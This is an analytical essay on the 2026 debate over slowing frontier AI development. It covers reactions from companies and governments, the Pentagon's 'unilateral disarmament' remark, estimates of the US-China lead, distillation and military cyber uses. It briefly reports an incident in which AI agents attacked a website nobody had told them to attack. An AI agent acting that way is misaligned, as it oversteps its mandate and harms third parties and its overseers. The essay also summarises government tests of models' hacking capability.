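The heads of three rival companies responded the same day. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes xAI, quoted the essay on X about an hour after it appeared and wrote, "Dario is right." The news site Axios, in a passage Mok quotes, found this surprising because Musk had not joined earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. But he had signed the 2023 open letter.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", said his company had been discussing the subject for weeks, and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), a software developer's blog post, reproduces his message. Altman also told Fortune, in an interview released that day, that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

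Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, wrote in the evening that "the details need working through, but the direction is correct". He linked the essay to his company's proposal for an industry-wide standards body.

Altman accepted the first step outright, Hassabis accepted the general direction, and Musk expressed agreement without committing his company to anything. None of the three posts mentions China, export controls or the cap. Reports that the leading companies had agreed to slow down overstated the posts, since, at most, two companies had agreed to admit evaluators.

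Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, also expressed support, according to Parekh (2026) in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*. Parekh counts Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, as the main dissenter, but Huang spoke two days before the essay was published, so he cannot have been responding to it.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, rejected slowing AI, the Hungarian newspaper Népszava reported on 17 September in *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt* ("The Pentagon considers it a national security interest for the US to win the AI race"). His refusal was a practical problem for the second step. Leicht argued that if even one major developer stays out, the world faces almost as much risk as before. A company that slows down while Meta does not may also lose customers to Meta, which is the argument about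 China applied to companies. Governments can solve this problem among domestic companies by passing a law.

They may need to act in any case, because competition law can stop rival companies from agreeing to hold back. Amodei acknowledged that some useful coordination was "legally challenging", and Leicht noted that some people thought the president could use antitrust rules to block it.

Other critics suspected a commercial motive. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. The BBC reported the remark and Global Times repeated it. Karpf (2026) made the complaint more carefully in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and was preparing to sell shares to the public, with a forecast of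 a $30 trillion market for its products. Anthropic's lead gave it an obvious interest in all companies slowing down together.

Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and he did not defend the current speed. No one can tell from Anthropic's interest whether the plan is a good one. Huang's opposition suited his business equally well, since Nvidia sells the chips that companies train their models on.

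### Trump's reply

Trump first rejected the idea while he was in Ireland. He told reporters that the United States was "leading China on AI", that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. He blamed opposition to AI on "very negative forces" that he said were frightening people with things that would not happen.

*Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that on 14 September Trump called the essay's premise a "sick conspiracy". Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, which he said the country already had. Népszava reports that he also argued the fears were unfounded because advanced AI would stay under human control.

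Trump's first argument was much the same as the one Stanley would make nine days later. It is a fair reply to anyone who wants Americans to slow down regardless of what China does, but it does not address Amodei's cap, which was meant to preserve the lead that Trump wanted to keep. Trump and Amodei disagreed about whether the country could give up part of that lead for the sake of safety, and Trump did not discuss that question.

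The claim about human control is the weaker argument. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked a website nobody had told them to attack, so people do not keep control of AI automatically. Trump took this risk seriously in his own June memorandum, which demanded "controllable" systems. His administration also held back American models that month. According to Parekh, it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. Companies could still develop their next models, but the administration had delayed the release of existing ones for American companies alone, and it evidently thought the country could tolerate the delay.

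On 15 September, Leicht named Trump's opposition as a serious obstacle. The plan's second step needed government support, and Trump had made clear that he would not give it. Grech noted on 17 September that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the plan since Trump attacked it.

### Beijing's reply

Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, responded on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI and serve nobody's interests. According to TechRadar, Beijing said the calls for a slowdown came from a "Cold War playbook".

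Stan is probably mistaken in reporting a second official response, in which the commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Stan took the remark from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. According to the newspaper, the ministry made it some days before the essay came out, in answer to American accusations that Chinese companies were distilling American models. The remark was most likely about those accusations.

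Global Times also collected criticism from three Chinese specialists. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, called the proposal hostile and said it contradicted itself, because Amodei admitted that slowing AI worldwide would need China's cooperation but in the same essay asked for restrictions to hold China back. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance, thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said companies gain from describing AI as more powerful and dangerous than it is, because a firm that governments regard as "strategic infrastructure" has more political influence and a higher valuation.

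State newspapers choose their experts carefully, and none of the three praised the plan, but Xiang had found a real difficulty. The two halves of the plan interfere with each other, although they do not strictly contradict each other, since rivals can negotiate while they compete, as Washington and Moscow did over nuclear tests in 1963. Osgood wanted the opponent to see clearly that a first step made it safer. Chinese leaders reading Amodei's essay would have found a request to cut off their chips immediately and an offer to cooperate at some later stage. Amodei did little to soften this when he told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China", a remark that Shultz (2026) mocked in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*.

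Singer attributed China's reaction to geopolitics and to fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain China's economy. He thought China's position might change once Chinese companies saw evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Guo's remarks are compatible with this view. He objected to how Americans were talking about AI and presented China as a defender of global governance, but he did not rule out an agreement.

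By Monday evening, though, both governments had rejected the proposal, each citing the other's behaviour. John Strand, who owns a computer security company, told TechRadar that the situation felt like the start of an atomic arms race. He expected that until China, the United States and the main AI companies held talks together, limits adopted by single companies or countries would struggle to last. He added that the nuclear powers had eventually begun to talk once the consequences looked serious enough.

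### The Air Force secretary and Congress

Later in the week, Troy Meink, the secretary of the Air Force, made the Pentagon's position more explicit. He told Politico that winning the AI race and staying ahead was probably one of the most important things the United States had to do, for both military and economic reasons, and that the country could not lose. Népszava reported these remarks on 17 September, citing Politico, and also gave the Pentagon's reasoning that a US slowdown would give the country's adversaries a chance to gain ground.

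Népszava's account is a translation of someone else's reporting, and it wrongly attributes Hubinger's 10 percent estimate to a former Anthropic employee, which may not be its only error. It is reliable enough for the substance of what Meink said, but not for his exact words. By that account, the argument was already in use at the Pentagon almost a week before Stanley called a slowdown "unilateral disarmament".

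Meink was defending the goal that the country must not lose. That goal does not settle how fast the country has to go to win, and someone who thinks its lead is comfortable can agree with everything he said and still support a modest slowdown.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, criticised the Pentagon over how safely it uses AI, whereas Meink had been talking about whether the country stays ahead. Blumenthal said a runaway AI that breaks into websites and damages systems was as possible at the Pentagon as at any other organisation. He thought the department could be very good at assessing such risks but had so far avoided the responsibility. A government could address both men's concerns by testing its systems more thoroughly while companies developed new models at full speed, so Blumenthal's criticism does not by itself support a slowdown.

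The same is largely true of the proposal from Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, who asked Congress that week to pass new AI legislation without delay. The legislation would create new procedures for reviewing AI systems and require human judgement in decisions made by autonomous ones. Long reviews might slow companies down, but only as a side effect. By contrast, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont had long argued for slowing development itself, mainly out of concern for jobs.

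Few observers expected Congress to act soon. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described Congress as divided and inactive on the subject, and thought major safety legislation and global cooperation were both unlikely before a serious incident. Leicht also doubted that Congress would act in time.

Outside government, arguments against the plan were becoming shorter and blunter. On 16 September, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026), an opinion piece, sided with Trump. Its title did not mention the plan's cap, export controls or conditions. Amodei kept arguing for a slower pace and published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in November. But it was hard for the Pentagon to listen to him because Michael was still calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

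Xi was due in Washington the following week. According to Shultz, Altman was the AI executive the White House reportedly planned to have at the state dinner.

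## What Stanley said on 23 September 2026

In a news report published at 10 p.m. Washington time on 23 September, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, Graham (2026) quotes Stanley as saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". Graham, rather than Stanley, described this as a response to "calls for a slowdown in AI development". Nextgov/FCW and Defense One, which cover the US government, both carried the report, but it counts as a single source because both ran the same story by the same reporter.

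The event, the audience, the question that prompted the remark and the exact day are all unconfirmed. Stanley may have spoken some time before the story came out. He was on stage on 22 September at DefenseTalks, a defence technology conference. But Harper's (2026) account of that conference, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, mentions neither a slowdown nor the two million users in Graham's headline, so there is no good reason to place the remark there.

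The missing question matters more than the missing venue because the meaning of Stanley's answer depends on it. If someone asked him whether the United States should slow down while China carried on, his answer was almost automatic, and many supporters of a slowdown would have given the same one. If someone asked him about Amodei's plan, he was making a much bolder and more doubtful claim, because that plan capped the American slowdown at the size of the American lead and ended in an agreement with China, which makes it hard to call unilateral.

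At DefenseTalks, Stanley said that a shortage of computing power for AI scared him. He said companies were putting AI into everything, and neither the Pentagon nor industry had the capacity to run it all. He wanted the Pentagon to be "more deliberate" and pick models of the right size for each job, which would reduce the cost of inference (running a trained model).

This worry is in tension with the case for developing AI as fast as possible. Training the next frontier model uses computing power that could otherwise run existing ones, so slower development might ease the shortage if the companies used the spare capacity for inference. For any job that a smaller model does well enough, the military loses little if the next frontier model arrives late. A delay may matter more for breaking into a well-defended network, where success could depend on having the best available model.

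### The two million users

The headline of Graham's report is about GenAI.mil, which a "top DOD official" said had more than two million users in one week. The official was evidently Stanley, since Graham writes that the Pentagon's top AI officer "also" made the slowdown remark.

The number is hard to believe if it means that two million different people used the platform in a week. The day before Graham's report, James Mazol, a deputy under secretary for research and engineering, told DefenseTalks that 1.7 million of the department's three million personnel "have used" it. That total covers everyone who has used the platform since December 2025, so the number of users in any one week cannot be higher.

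Stanley's two million probably counts visits or log-ins, or counts some people more than once. The Department of War put the total number of users at over 1.6 million in June, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reported 1.7 million on 1 September, a rise of roughly 100,000 over the summer. For Stanley's figure to count people, at least 300,000 more would have had to join in about three weeks, and nearly everyone who had ever tried the platform would have had to come back in the same week. Growth could have sped up in September, because ChatGPT and Grok had joined the site the day before Quiroz-Gutierrez's report and may have attracted many new users. Mazol, who also gave 1.7 million, may have been repeating an old figure.

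Mazol also estimated that about half a million people use generative AI "pretty much every day" to do their jobs. That is 17 percent of the workforce, and a third of the 1.5 million daily users that Emil Michael had claimed in June. It is probably the most useful of these numbers, although it is a rough guess.

The Pentagon's counts of AI agents are just as imprecise. An official said in April that staff had created 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil, but Stanley told Congress in May that the platform had deployed more than 60,000. By the summer the department was citing "hundreds of thousands". Creating an agent and deploying one may be different things, which would explain why the May figure is lower.

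These figures have little bearing on a slowdown, because a slowdown would leave the models already on GenAI.mil in place. Having many users makes the military more dependent on AI, and so gives it a stronger interest in good models, but the number of users doesn't show how soon it needs the next one.

### Stanley on America's allies

Two weeks earlier, on 9 September, Stanley had compared the United States with its allies at the Billington Cybersecurity Summit in Washington. He spoke the day after Jacob Coxon's resignation posts and three days before Amodei's essay. The Next Web's *Pentagon AI chief says US allies lack the resources to keep pace* (2026), which takes his words from the Guardian and Inside AI News, quotes him as saying "they don't have the scale that we do" and reports that he said the same of their resources and experience. He was referring to NATO members and the Five Eyes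 intelligence partners (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and he added that his office was helping them avoid mistakes the Pentagon had made.

The claim that the allies are unlikely to catch up soon is the outlet's interpretation. In the quoted words, Stanley describes a gap at one moment and makes no forecast.

His comments support the later argument in one respect. If no ally has frontier companies to match the American ones, no ally could keep the democracies ahead while American companies slowed down. Amodei's second step, coordination among companies in democratic countries, would then in practice be a slowdown by a few American firms, which strengthens the case for calling it unilateral.

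The comments weaken the argument in another respect. A slowdown in model development would leave the US military's advantages in money, experience and scale largely in place. If those advantages explain why it is so far ahead of Britain's or Germany's, a few months' difference in the quality of the best model explains less of the gap. The Next Web also pointed to Ukraine, which has a fraction of the Five Eyes countries' resources but has had a large effect on the battlefield with cheap autonomous systems that it adapts every few weeks. Ukraine's success shows that military strength doesn't always depend on having the best model, though it doesn't show that frontier AI is useless in war.

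Stanley did not mention China in the quoted comments. A country can be far ahead of its allies and only slightly ahead of its rival, so the September comparison does not measure the lead that a slowdown would put at risk.

### Expectations before the Trump–Xi meeting

The word "unilateral" gets some of its force from the timing, because the two governments that could have made a slowdown mutual were about to meet. On 11 September, *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (Hendrix, 2026) described the meeting as two weeks away, or around 25 September. Graham's report came out about two days before the expected date.

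Analysts expected AI to feature heavily. The Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, published two pieces at the start of the week after Amodei's essay. *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assesses the "new commitments" from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, although at most two companies had promised anything definite. *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) puts AI at the top of the two leaders' agenda because of concern about catastrophic risks. The rest of its headline is "Don't count them out either", so it forecast that a joint slowdown was unlikely but possible.

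Trump's public statements did not suggest that he would ask for one. On 21 September he floated an "AI Force" to boost the industry (Graham, 2026, *Trump floats ‘AI Force’ to boost industry*). He wrote that "we will cherish it, help it, and watch over it, as it grows", and that the government would also be looking for "BAD". This left room for some supervision, but he was plainly promising growth.

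Stanley's remark is weak evidence that the Pentagon had studied the question and reached its own conclusion. Trump had rejected the slowdown nine days earlier, and an official in Stanley's position would have been expected to repeat the president's view. Stanley could also have had a negotiating reason, since a government that means to ask a rival for mutual restraint weakens its bargaining position if it promises to restrain itself whatever happens. Aneurin Bevan made a similar point about Britain's bomb in 1957. That reason is sensible, but there is no sign that it was Stanley's. No one has reported that he helped set the agenda, and Trump did not mention a bargain when he rejected the slowdown.

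(Two months later Trump and Xi did reach an understanding on AI, but about its use and not its pace. Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, report that the Treasury secretary counted it among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.)

### The argument in four steps

Six words are a conclusion, and the reasoning behind them has to be reconstructed. The following version is the simplest that would support what Stanley said:

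1. A slowdown would bind only the United States. (Stanley implied this by calling it "unilateral".)
2. China would continue. (He implied this too, although the quoted words do not name China.)
3. A lead in frontier AI gives a country a military advantage. (He implied this by comparing a slowdown to disarmament.)
4. Losing that lead would be worse than the risks of continuing. (He neither stated nor implied this in the quoted words, but the argument fails without it.)

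Therefore the United States should not slow down.

Stanley asserted none of the four steps outright, though others at the Pentagon had come closer. On 17 September, Népszava summarised the department's reasoning as being that slower development would let America's adversaries gain ground, which amounts to the first two steps together. Troy Meink, the Air Force secretary, had said that week that the country must not lose the AI race.

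The argument also has a gap between its second and fourth steps. If the slowdown were short and the American lead long, China's developers could continue at full speed and still not catch up. The argument therefore needs a premise about how long the slowdown would last compared with the lead, and Stanley does not state one in the quoted words.

The third step is easy to confuse with a claim about adoption. *Cameron Stanley*, his official biography from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, describes his job as speeding up the department's adoption of data, analytics and AI "to generate decision advantage", which roughly means making better decisions faster than an opponent. That advantage comes from using AI well. A military with the second-best model in every headquarters might beat one with the best model stuck in procurement, and the Pentagon itself did not put ChatGPT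 on GenAI.mil until 31 August. To get from the biography to the third step, Stanley would have to show that having the newest model adds something important to good adoption. That may well be true in hacking, where a small difference in skill can decide whether an attack succeeds, but it is much less likely for drafting job descriptions.

Jackie Singh, who writes the newsletter *Hacking, but Legal*, had complained two weeks earlier that the Pentagon takes the race for granted. *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026) picks out a sentence on page five of Hegseth's January memorandum that begins "In the AI arms race". The sentence comes under a heading about system architecture and concerns how quickly the department should be able to swap software components. Hegseth never argued there that an arms race exists. Singh also objects that nobody outside the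 AI companies can measure who is winning, so the public depends on figures from people who profit from the race.

Her first complaint is accurate but a little unfair, because a six-page order telling senior leaders and commanders how to carry out a policy would not be expected to defend the premise. Her second is more serious. Outsiders can test the models that companies release, but not the stronger in-house models that would show how large the lead is. Singh wrote this before Stanley's remark, but the objection also applies to his argument, because officials who cannot measure the lead cannot say how much would be lost by slowing down.

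The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Hegseth's January judgement about "imperfect alignment" was similar, but it concerned adoption. It is also a mistake to frame the step as a choice between two disasters, because a slowdown would not remove all the risk of AI getting out of control, and continuing would not guarantee that the United States kept its lead. The comparison should be between how much a slowdown would change the probability of each disaster.

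Let $q$ be the amount by which a slowdown raises the chance of losing the lead, and $L$ the harm if that happens. Let $r$ be the amount by which it lowers the chance of a catastrophic loss of control, and $C$ the harm from that. Leaving other costs and benefits aside, Stanley's conclusion follows only if

$$qL > rC.$$

Suppose losing the lead would be twice as bad as the catastrophe, which is more than most supporters of a slowdown would grant. A slowdown would still be worth doing if it raised the chance of losing the lead by one percentage point and cut the chance of the catastrophe by five. If it instead raised the first by five points and cut the second by one, Stanley would be right by a wide margin. These numbers are invented, but they show that someone can fear a Chinese lead more than anything else and still favour a slowdown. Neither Stanley nor Hegseth estimated either probability,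 and Amodei did not quantify the benefit of slowing down.

### One-sided slowdowns and slowdowns in general

Hugh Gaitskell's complaint about the unilateralists left room for both sides to disarm together. Read strictly, Stanley's words also leave room for a slowdown that China joins and that each country can check. His argument applies only to American companies slowing down regardless of what China does. John Sherman's plain "No" to a six-month pause in 2023 left much less room for a joint slowdown.

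Amodei's second step falls between the two, because it is one-sided but lasts only as long as American companies stay ahead. It counts as disarmament only if a country can disarm by giving up part of its lead, without giving up all of it.

Stanley may have meant, more broadly, that every proposed slowdown would turn out to be one-sided, whatever its proponents intended, because China would not take part or would cheat. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that this fear is reasonable. But on this reading, the first two steps of his argument are predictions about Chinese behaviour, which he would need to support with evidence, not just by calling a slowdown "unilateral".

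The broader reading is probably closer to what the administration wanted, since Trump had dismissed the whole idea and Graham presented the remark as an answer to calls for a slowdown in general. But the six words support only the narrower reading. The two could have been distinguished by asking Stanley whether he would back a slowdown if inspectors could confirm that China was keeping to it.

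## How much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing

If the United States slows down and China does not, the risk to the United States depends first on how large its lead is at the start. Stanley gave no figure, but several organisations have tried to measure the lead.

### Estimates of the lead

Epoch AI, a research group, has the longest record of the gap between American and Chinese models. It combines results from many tests into one score per model, on a scale where Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 has 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 has 150. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months, and every model at the frontier was American.

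The scores are approximate. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025, scored 144.6 points, with an uncertainty range of about 141 to 147. The top score rose by roughly one and a half points a month between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so that range equals about four months of progress.

The US government makes its own estimates through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May, CAISI (2026) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In hacking, it matched a Claude model from February, a lag of four months.

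CAISI uses item response theory, a statistical method for estimating each task's difficulty and each model's ability based on which models solved which tasks. On its scale, 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task, so a model that solves half of a set of tasks would solve about 91 percent of them if it gained 400 points.

The size of the measured lead depends heavily on the choice of tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 93. On PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and Mythos Preview 80. Strong models now answer nearly every GPQA Diamond question correctly, so the test is a poor measure of the differences between them. CAISI keeps PortBench private, so developers can't train on it. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 ranked between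 Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a test that CAISI wrote.

Some estimates measure how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind closed ones. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this lag is a rough guide to the gap between the United States and China. In 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag at four months. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

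Other estimates use percentages and make the race look much closer. Stanford University's AI Index reported a gap of 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) traces the number to Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, and gives the 2023 gap as 17 percent. If the top model has about 1,500 points on Arena's scale, 2.7 percent is about 40 points, and under the usual rating formula the top model would win about 56 of every 100 comparisons with the other. This gap reflects which model people prefer and does not convert into months of lead.

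In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3 percent, "the lowest on record". Stanford's April figure was no higher, so the newspaper was probably rounding that figure or using a different measure.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July cast doubt on all these estimates. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), the model beat the best American ones in Arena's test of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see) and ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in the general ranking. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded that China had caught up. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes him under a headline that puts the gap at a couple of weeks.

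The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *On Kimi K3*. He thought the model was at least four months behind, probably six, and did better on benchmarks than in practical use. His estimate is more plausible than a couple of weeks, because K3 fell well short of the American models when the British and American governments tested its hacking ability. A lead of four to eight months fits most of the evidence up to July, though the lead may have changed since.

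### What outsiders can measure

Outsiders can test released models, so Jackie Singh's objection that they cannot measure who is winning is too broad. CAISI and UK AISI, which sell no models, ran their own tests. CAISI does have a non-commercial interest, because its parent agency, NIST, describes it as a key part of NIST's work to advance American leadership in AI. But its finding that Chinese models lag agrees with Epoch's.

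Singh has a stronger case about the models that companies keep to themselves. The security researcher Carlos Perez told The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, that China has such models too, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than it appears. The AI policy researcher Lennart Heim thinks the United States leads on most measures, but he told TIME that "the best metrics are the numbers we don't have".

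The uncertainty is a problem for Stanley's supporters as well as for Amodei's cap. An inspector inside an American company could reveal only how advanced American AI is, which isn't enough to measure the gap.

### What sets China's pace

Chinese developers say their main difficulty is a shortage of computing power. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that executives at a January conference in Beijing cited limited capacity and American export controls on advanced chips. American computing infrastructure was ten to a hundred times larger than China's. Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20 percent. These statements came six months before the release of Kimi K3, and executives asking their own government for help have a reason to sound pessimistic.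 But the shortage did lead companies to put current projects ahead of longer-term research.

The United States began restricting exports of high-end chips in 2022. It has since loosened some of the rules, and by June the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. The Cipher Brief reported that none had arrived because Beijing was steering its companies towards Chinese suppliers. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* warns that export controls may speed up China's efforts to make advanced chips itself, in which case they would slow China now but help it later.

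Smuggling weakens the controls by an unknown amount. A House committee concluded in 2025 that DeepSeek had built its models at least partly on restricted American chips. Some of those chips could have been smuggled into China and others bought before the rules tightened, and tougher enforcement can stop only the smuggling.

If American companies trained their next models in December instead of October, that would not directly change the chips or researchers available to Chinese companies. China's progress depends on American companies only to the extent that Chinese companies learn from American models.

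### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains a weaker one, the student, on the answers. The developer needs only the teacher's outputs, so it can distill a model that it can't copy directly. Elbaum's example is a 2023 Stanford experiment that produced a capable student for $600, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama model. The comparison exaggerates the saving, because the Stanford team started from a Llama model that Meta had already trained, and the $600 covered only the distillation.

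According to Global Times, China's commerce ministry made the remark about "technological hegemony" shortly before Amodei's essay, in response to American accusations that Chinese companies were doing this.

It is unclear how much of the narrowing gap distillation explains. Elbaum calls it a major driver, but the falling percentages he cites would look the same if Chinese researchers had improved their own methods instead.

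Distillation seems to play some part, judging by Kimi K3. Mowshowitz thought the model "somewhat distilled" and closer to the American models in post-training (the later stage, when developers shape how a model behaves) than in pretraining. One would expect that pattern from a company that lacks chips but can collect a rival's answers. Distillation may also help explain why K3 was weak at hacking, as The Decoder suggests. The public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking requests, and a model cannot be trained on answers they withhold.

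The more China's progress depends on copying American models through distillation, the less it would catch up if American companies slowed down, since it would have fewer new models to copy. This is awkward for the administration, because an official who believes distillation is the main reason China keeps up should worry less about a short delay than one who credits Chinese researchers.

### A six-week delay

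Suppose, for illustration, that the United States is six months ahead and all American companies stop improving their best models for six weeks. If China keeps up its usual pace, the lead shrinks by a month and a half, to four and a half months. Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks for its own next model in November, but the best American models keep improving if OpenAI and Google continue.

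To allow for changes of pace, let one unit be a month of progress at the usual speed. Let $L$ be the lead at the start, $d$ the length of the delay in months, and $u$ and $c$ the American and Chinese speeds in units per month. After the delay the lead is

$$L - cd.$$

Without the delay it would have been

$$L + (u - c)d.$$

The delay therefore leaves the American lead smaller than it would otherwise have been by $ud$, the progress the Americans would have made, as long as $c$ is the same with or without the delay. If China learns partly from new American models, $c$ is lower during the delay and the United States loses less of its lead.

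| Assumption | China gains in six weeks | Lead after the delay | Lead without the delay | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides keep their usual speed | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| A third of China's progress comes from new American models | 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| AI doubles the speed of American research only | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 3 |
| AI doubles the speed of research in both countries | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

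If AI speeds up only American research, a delay takes twice as much off the lead the United States would otherwise have had, but China gets no closer than it would at the usual speed. Whether the United States stays ahead depends on the lead that remains after the delay, and therefore on China's speed. For those who want the largest possible lead, the reduction matters more, and it depends mostly on American speed. Chhabra (2025) took this view in Senate testimony, recommending that the United States and its allies keep "as large of a lead as possible" in AI and in the science and manufacturing it could transform.

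The last row is the most worrying for supporters of a slowdown. At double speed, six units of progress take only three months, so a six-week delay uses up half the lead. Mowshowitz made a similar point when he wrote that China was fewer months behind than before "but the months are denser now". Amodei had given this acceleration as a reason to slow down, but it also means that a delay of the same length would use up more of the lead.

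The second row is probably too generous for such a short delay. Chinese companies could keep learning from the American models already on sale, and would be affected by the lack of newer ones only later. A company can also delay a model's release without delaying its training. Elbaum recommends something similar, giving the Pentagon exclusive access to a breakthrough model before its public release so that Chinese companies would have to wait to copy it.

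A longer slowdown would use up the lead after six months in the first and third cases, nine months in the second and three in the fourth. All of these are shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for. The size of the starting lead matters just as much. If it were only two weeks, as the headline about Kimi K3 claimed, a six-week delay at the usual speed would leave China a month ahead.

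Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures affect the race so little that it is unclear whether they help or hurt the United States. This is plausible for testing rules that delay a release by a few days. It is less plausible for a pause lasting months, which shrinks the US lead even in the example with distillation.

### The best model and the best-equipped military

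These estimates, given in months, are based on how well models do on tests, and an army does not get stronger on the day a company releases a new model. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, Plumb and Horowitz (2025) argue that adoption will decide whether the American or the Chinese military wins the AI race. Radha Plumb used to hold Stanley's job, and Michael Horowitz was a senior Pentagon official. They wanted the Pentagon to move faster, because it kept running successful trials that it then failed to expand. It did expand a command-and-control programme, which had a basic working version in 18 months and went into use around the world six months later.

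Two years from start to worldwide use is quick for the Pentagon, but three times as long as an eight-month lead. The Cipher Brief concludes that a lead of a few months is "effectively meaningless" for military purposes. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the site that once models are good enough, speed of deployment and access to operational data matter more than model quality.

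Elbaum takes the opposite view, that American military superiority derives from having the best models. But he also calls access to them only a necessary condition, since the military still has to integrate, test and deploy them. So the two sides disagree mainly about how good the models need to be, which depends on the task.

Slowing AI development can still set the military back, even if the Pentagon is slow to adopt new models. If the military needs eight months to put any new model to use, a model released six weeks late will reach soldiers six weeks late. The delay makes no difference only where the Pentagon has a backlog, with staff still testing or learning to use earlier models.

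There are signs of such a backlog. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of Hegseth's seven projects. On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of frontier AI suppliers on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without adding enough people and facilities to evaluate them. More suppliers make the military less dependent on any one company, as Emil Michael wanted after the dispute with Anthropic, but they also mean more models to test.

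Kane and Chaudhry worry most about reliability. On the HalluLens test, frontier models gave false answers to 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. The test dates from spring 2025, so those rates probably overstate the problem in current models. Officers may also trust a confident recommendation with exact coordinates more than they should. Rushing an evaluation can slow adoption, because soldiers who find out for themselves that a tool is unreliable stop using it.

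A better model also would not help a military unit that cannot connect to it. The Pentagon can use OpenAI's models only through the cloud, The Cipher Brief reports, and an enemy would try to cut that link early in a war.

For most of what the Pentagon does with AI, all this weakens the third step of Stanley's argument, that a lead in frontier AI gives a military advantage. It also weakens the argument that a slowdown would give the Pentagon time to catch up on testing. The Pentagon could use an extra six weeks that way only if it hired enough testers, and a slowdown by the companies would not make it hire them.

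### Hacking

Stanley's case is strongest in hacking, where a new model can be useful almost immediately. Hackers use software to attack software, so there are no vehicles to build and few soldiers to train. A guest on Luisa Rodriguez's podcast described the rivalry with China as an "adoption competition" rather than an arms race, but expected AI adoption to be fastest in cyberwarfare.

American models also have a clear advantage in cyberattacks. After Kimi K3 came out, the British and American governments tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The best American models turned an average of 20 of those flaws into attacks that could run any code, while K3 did this with none of them. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which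 would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 got to step 17 on average and the best American models to between 28 and 29.

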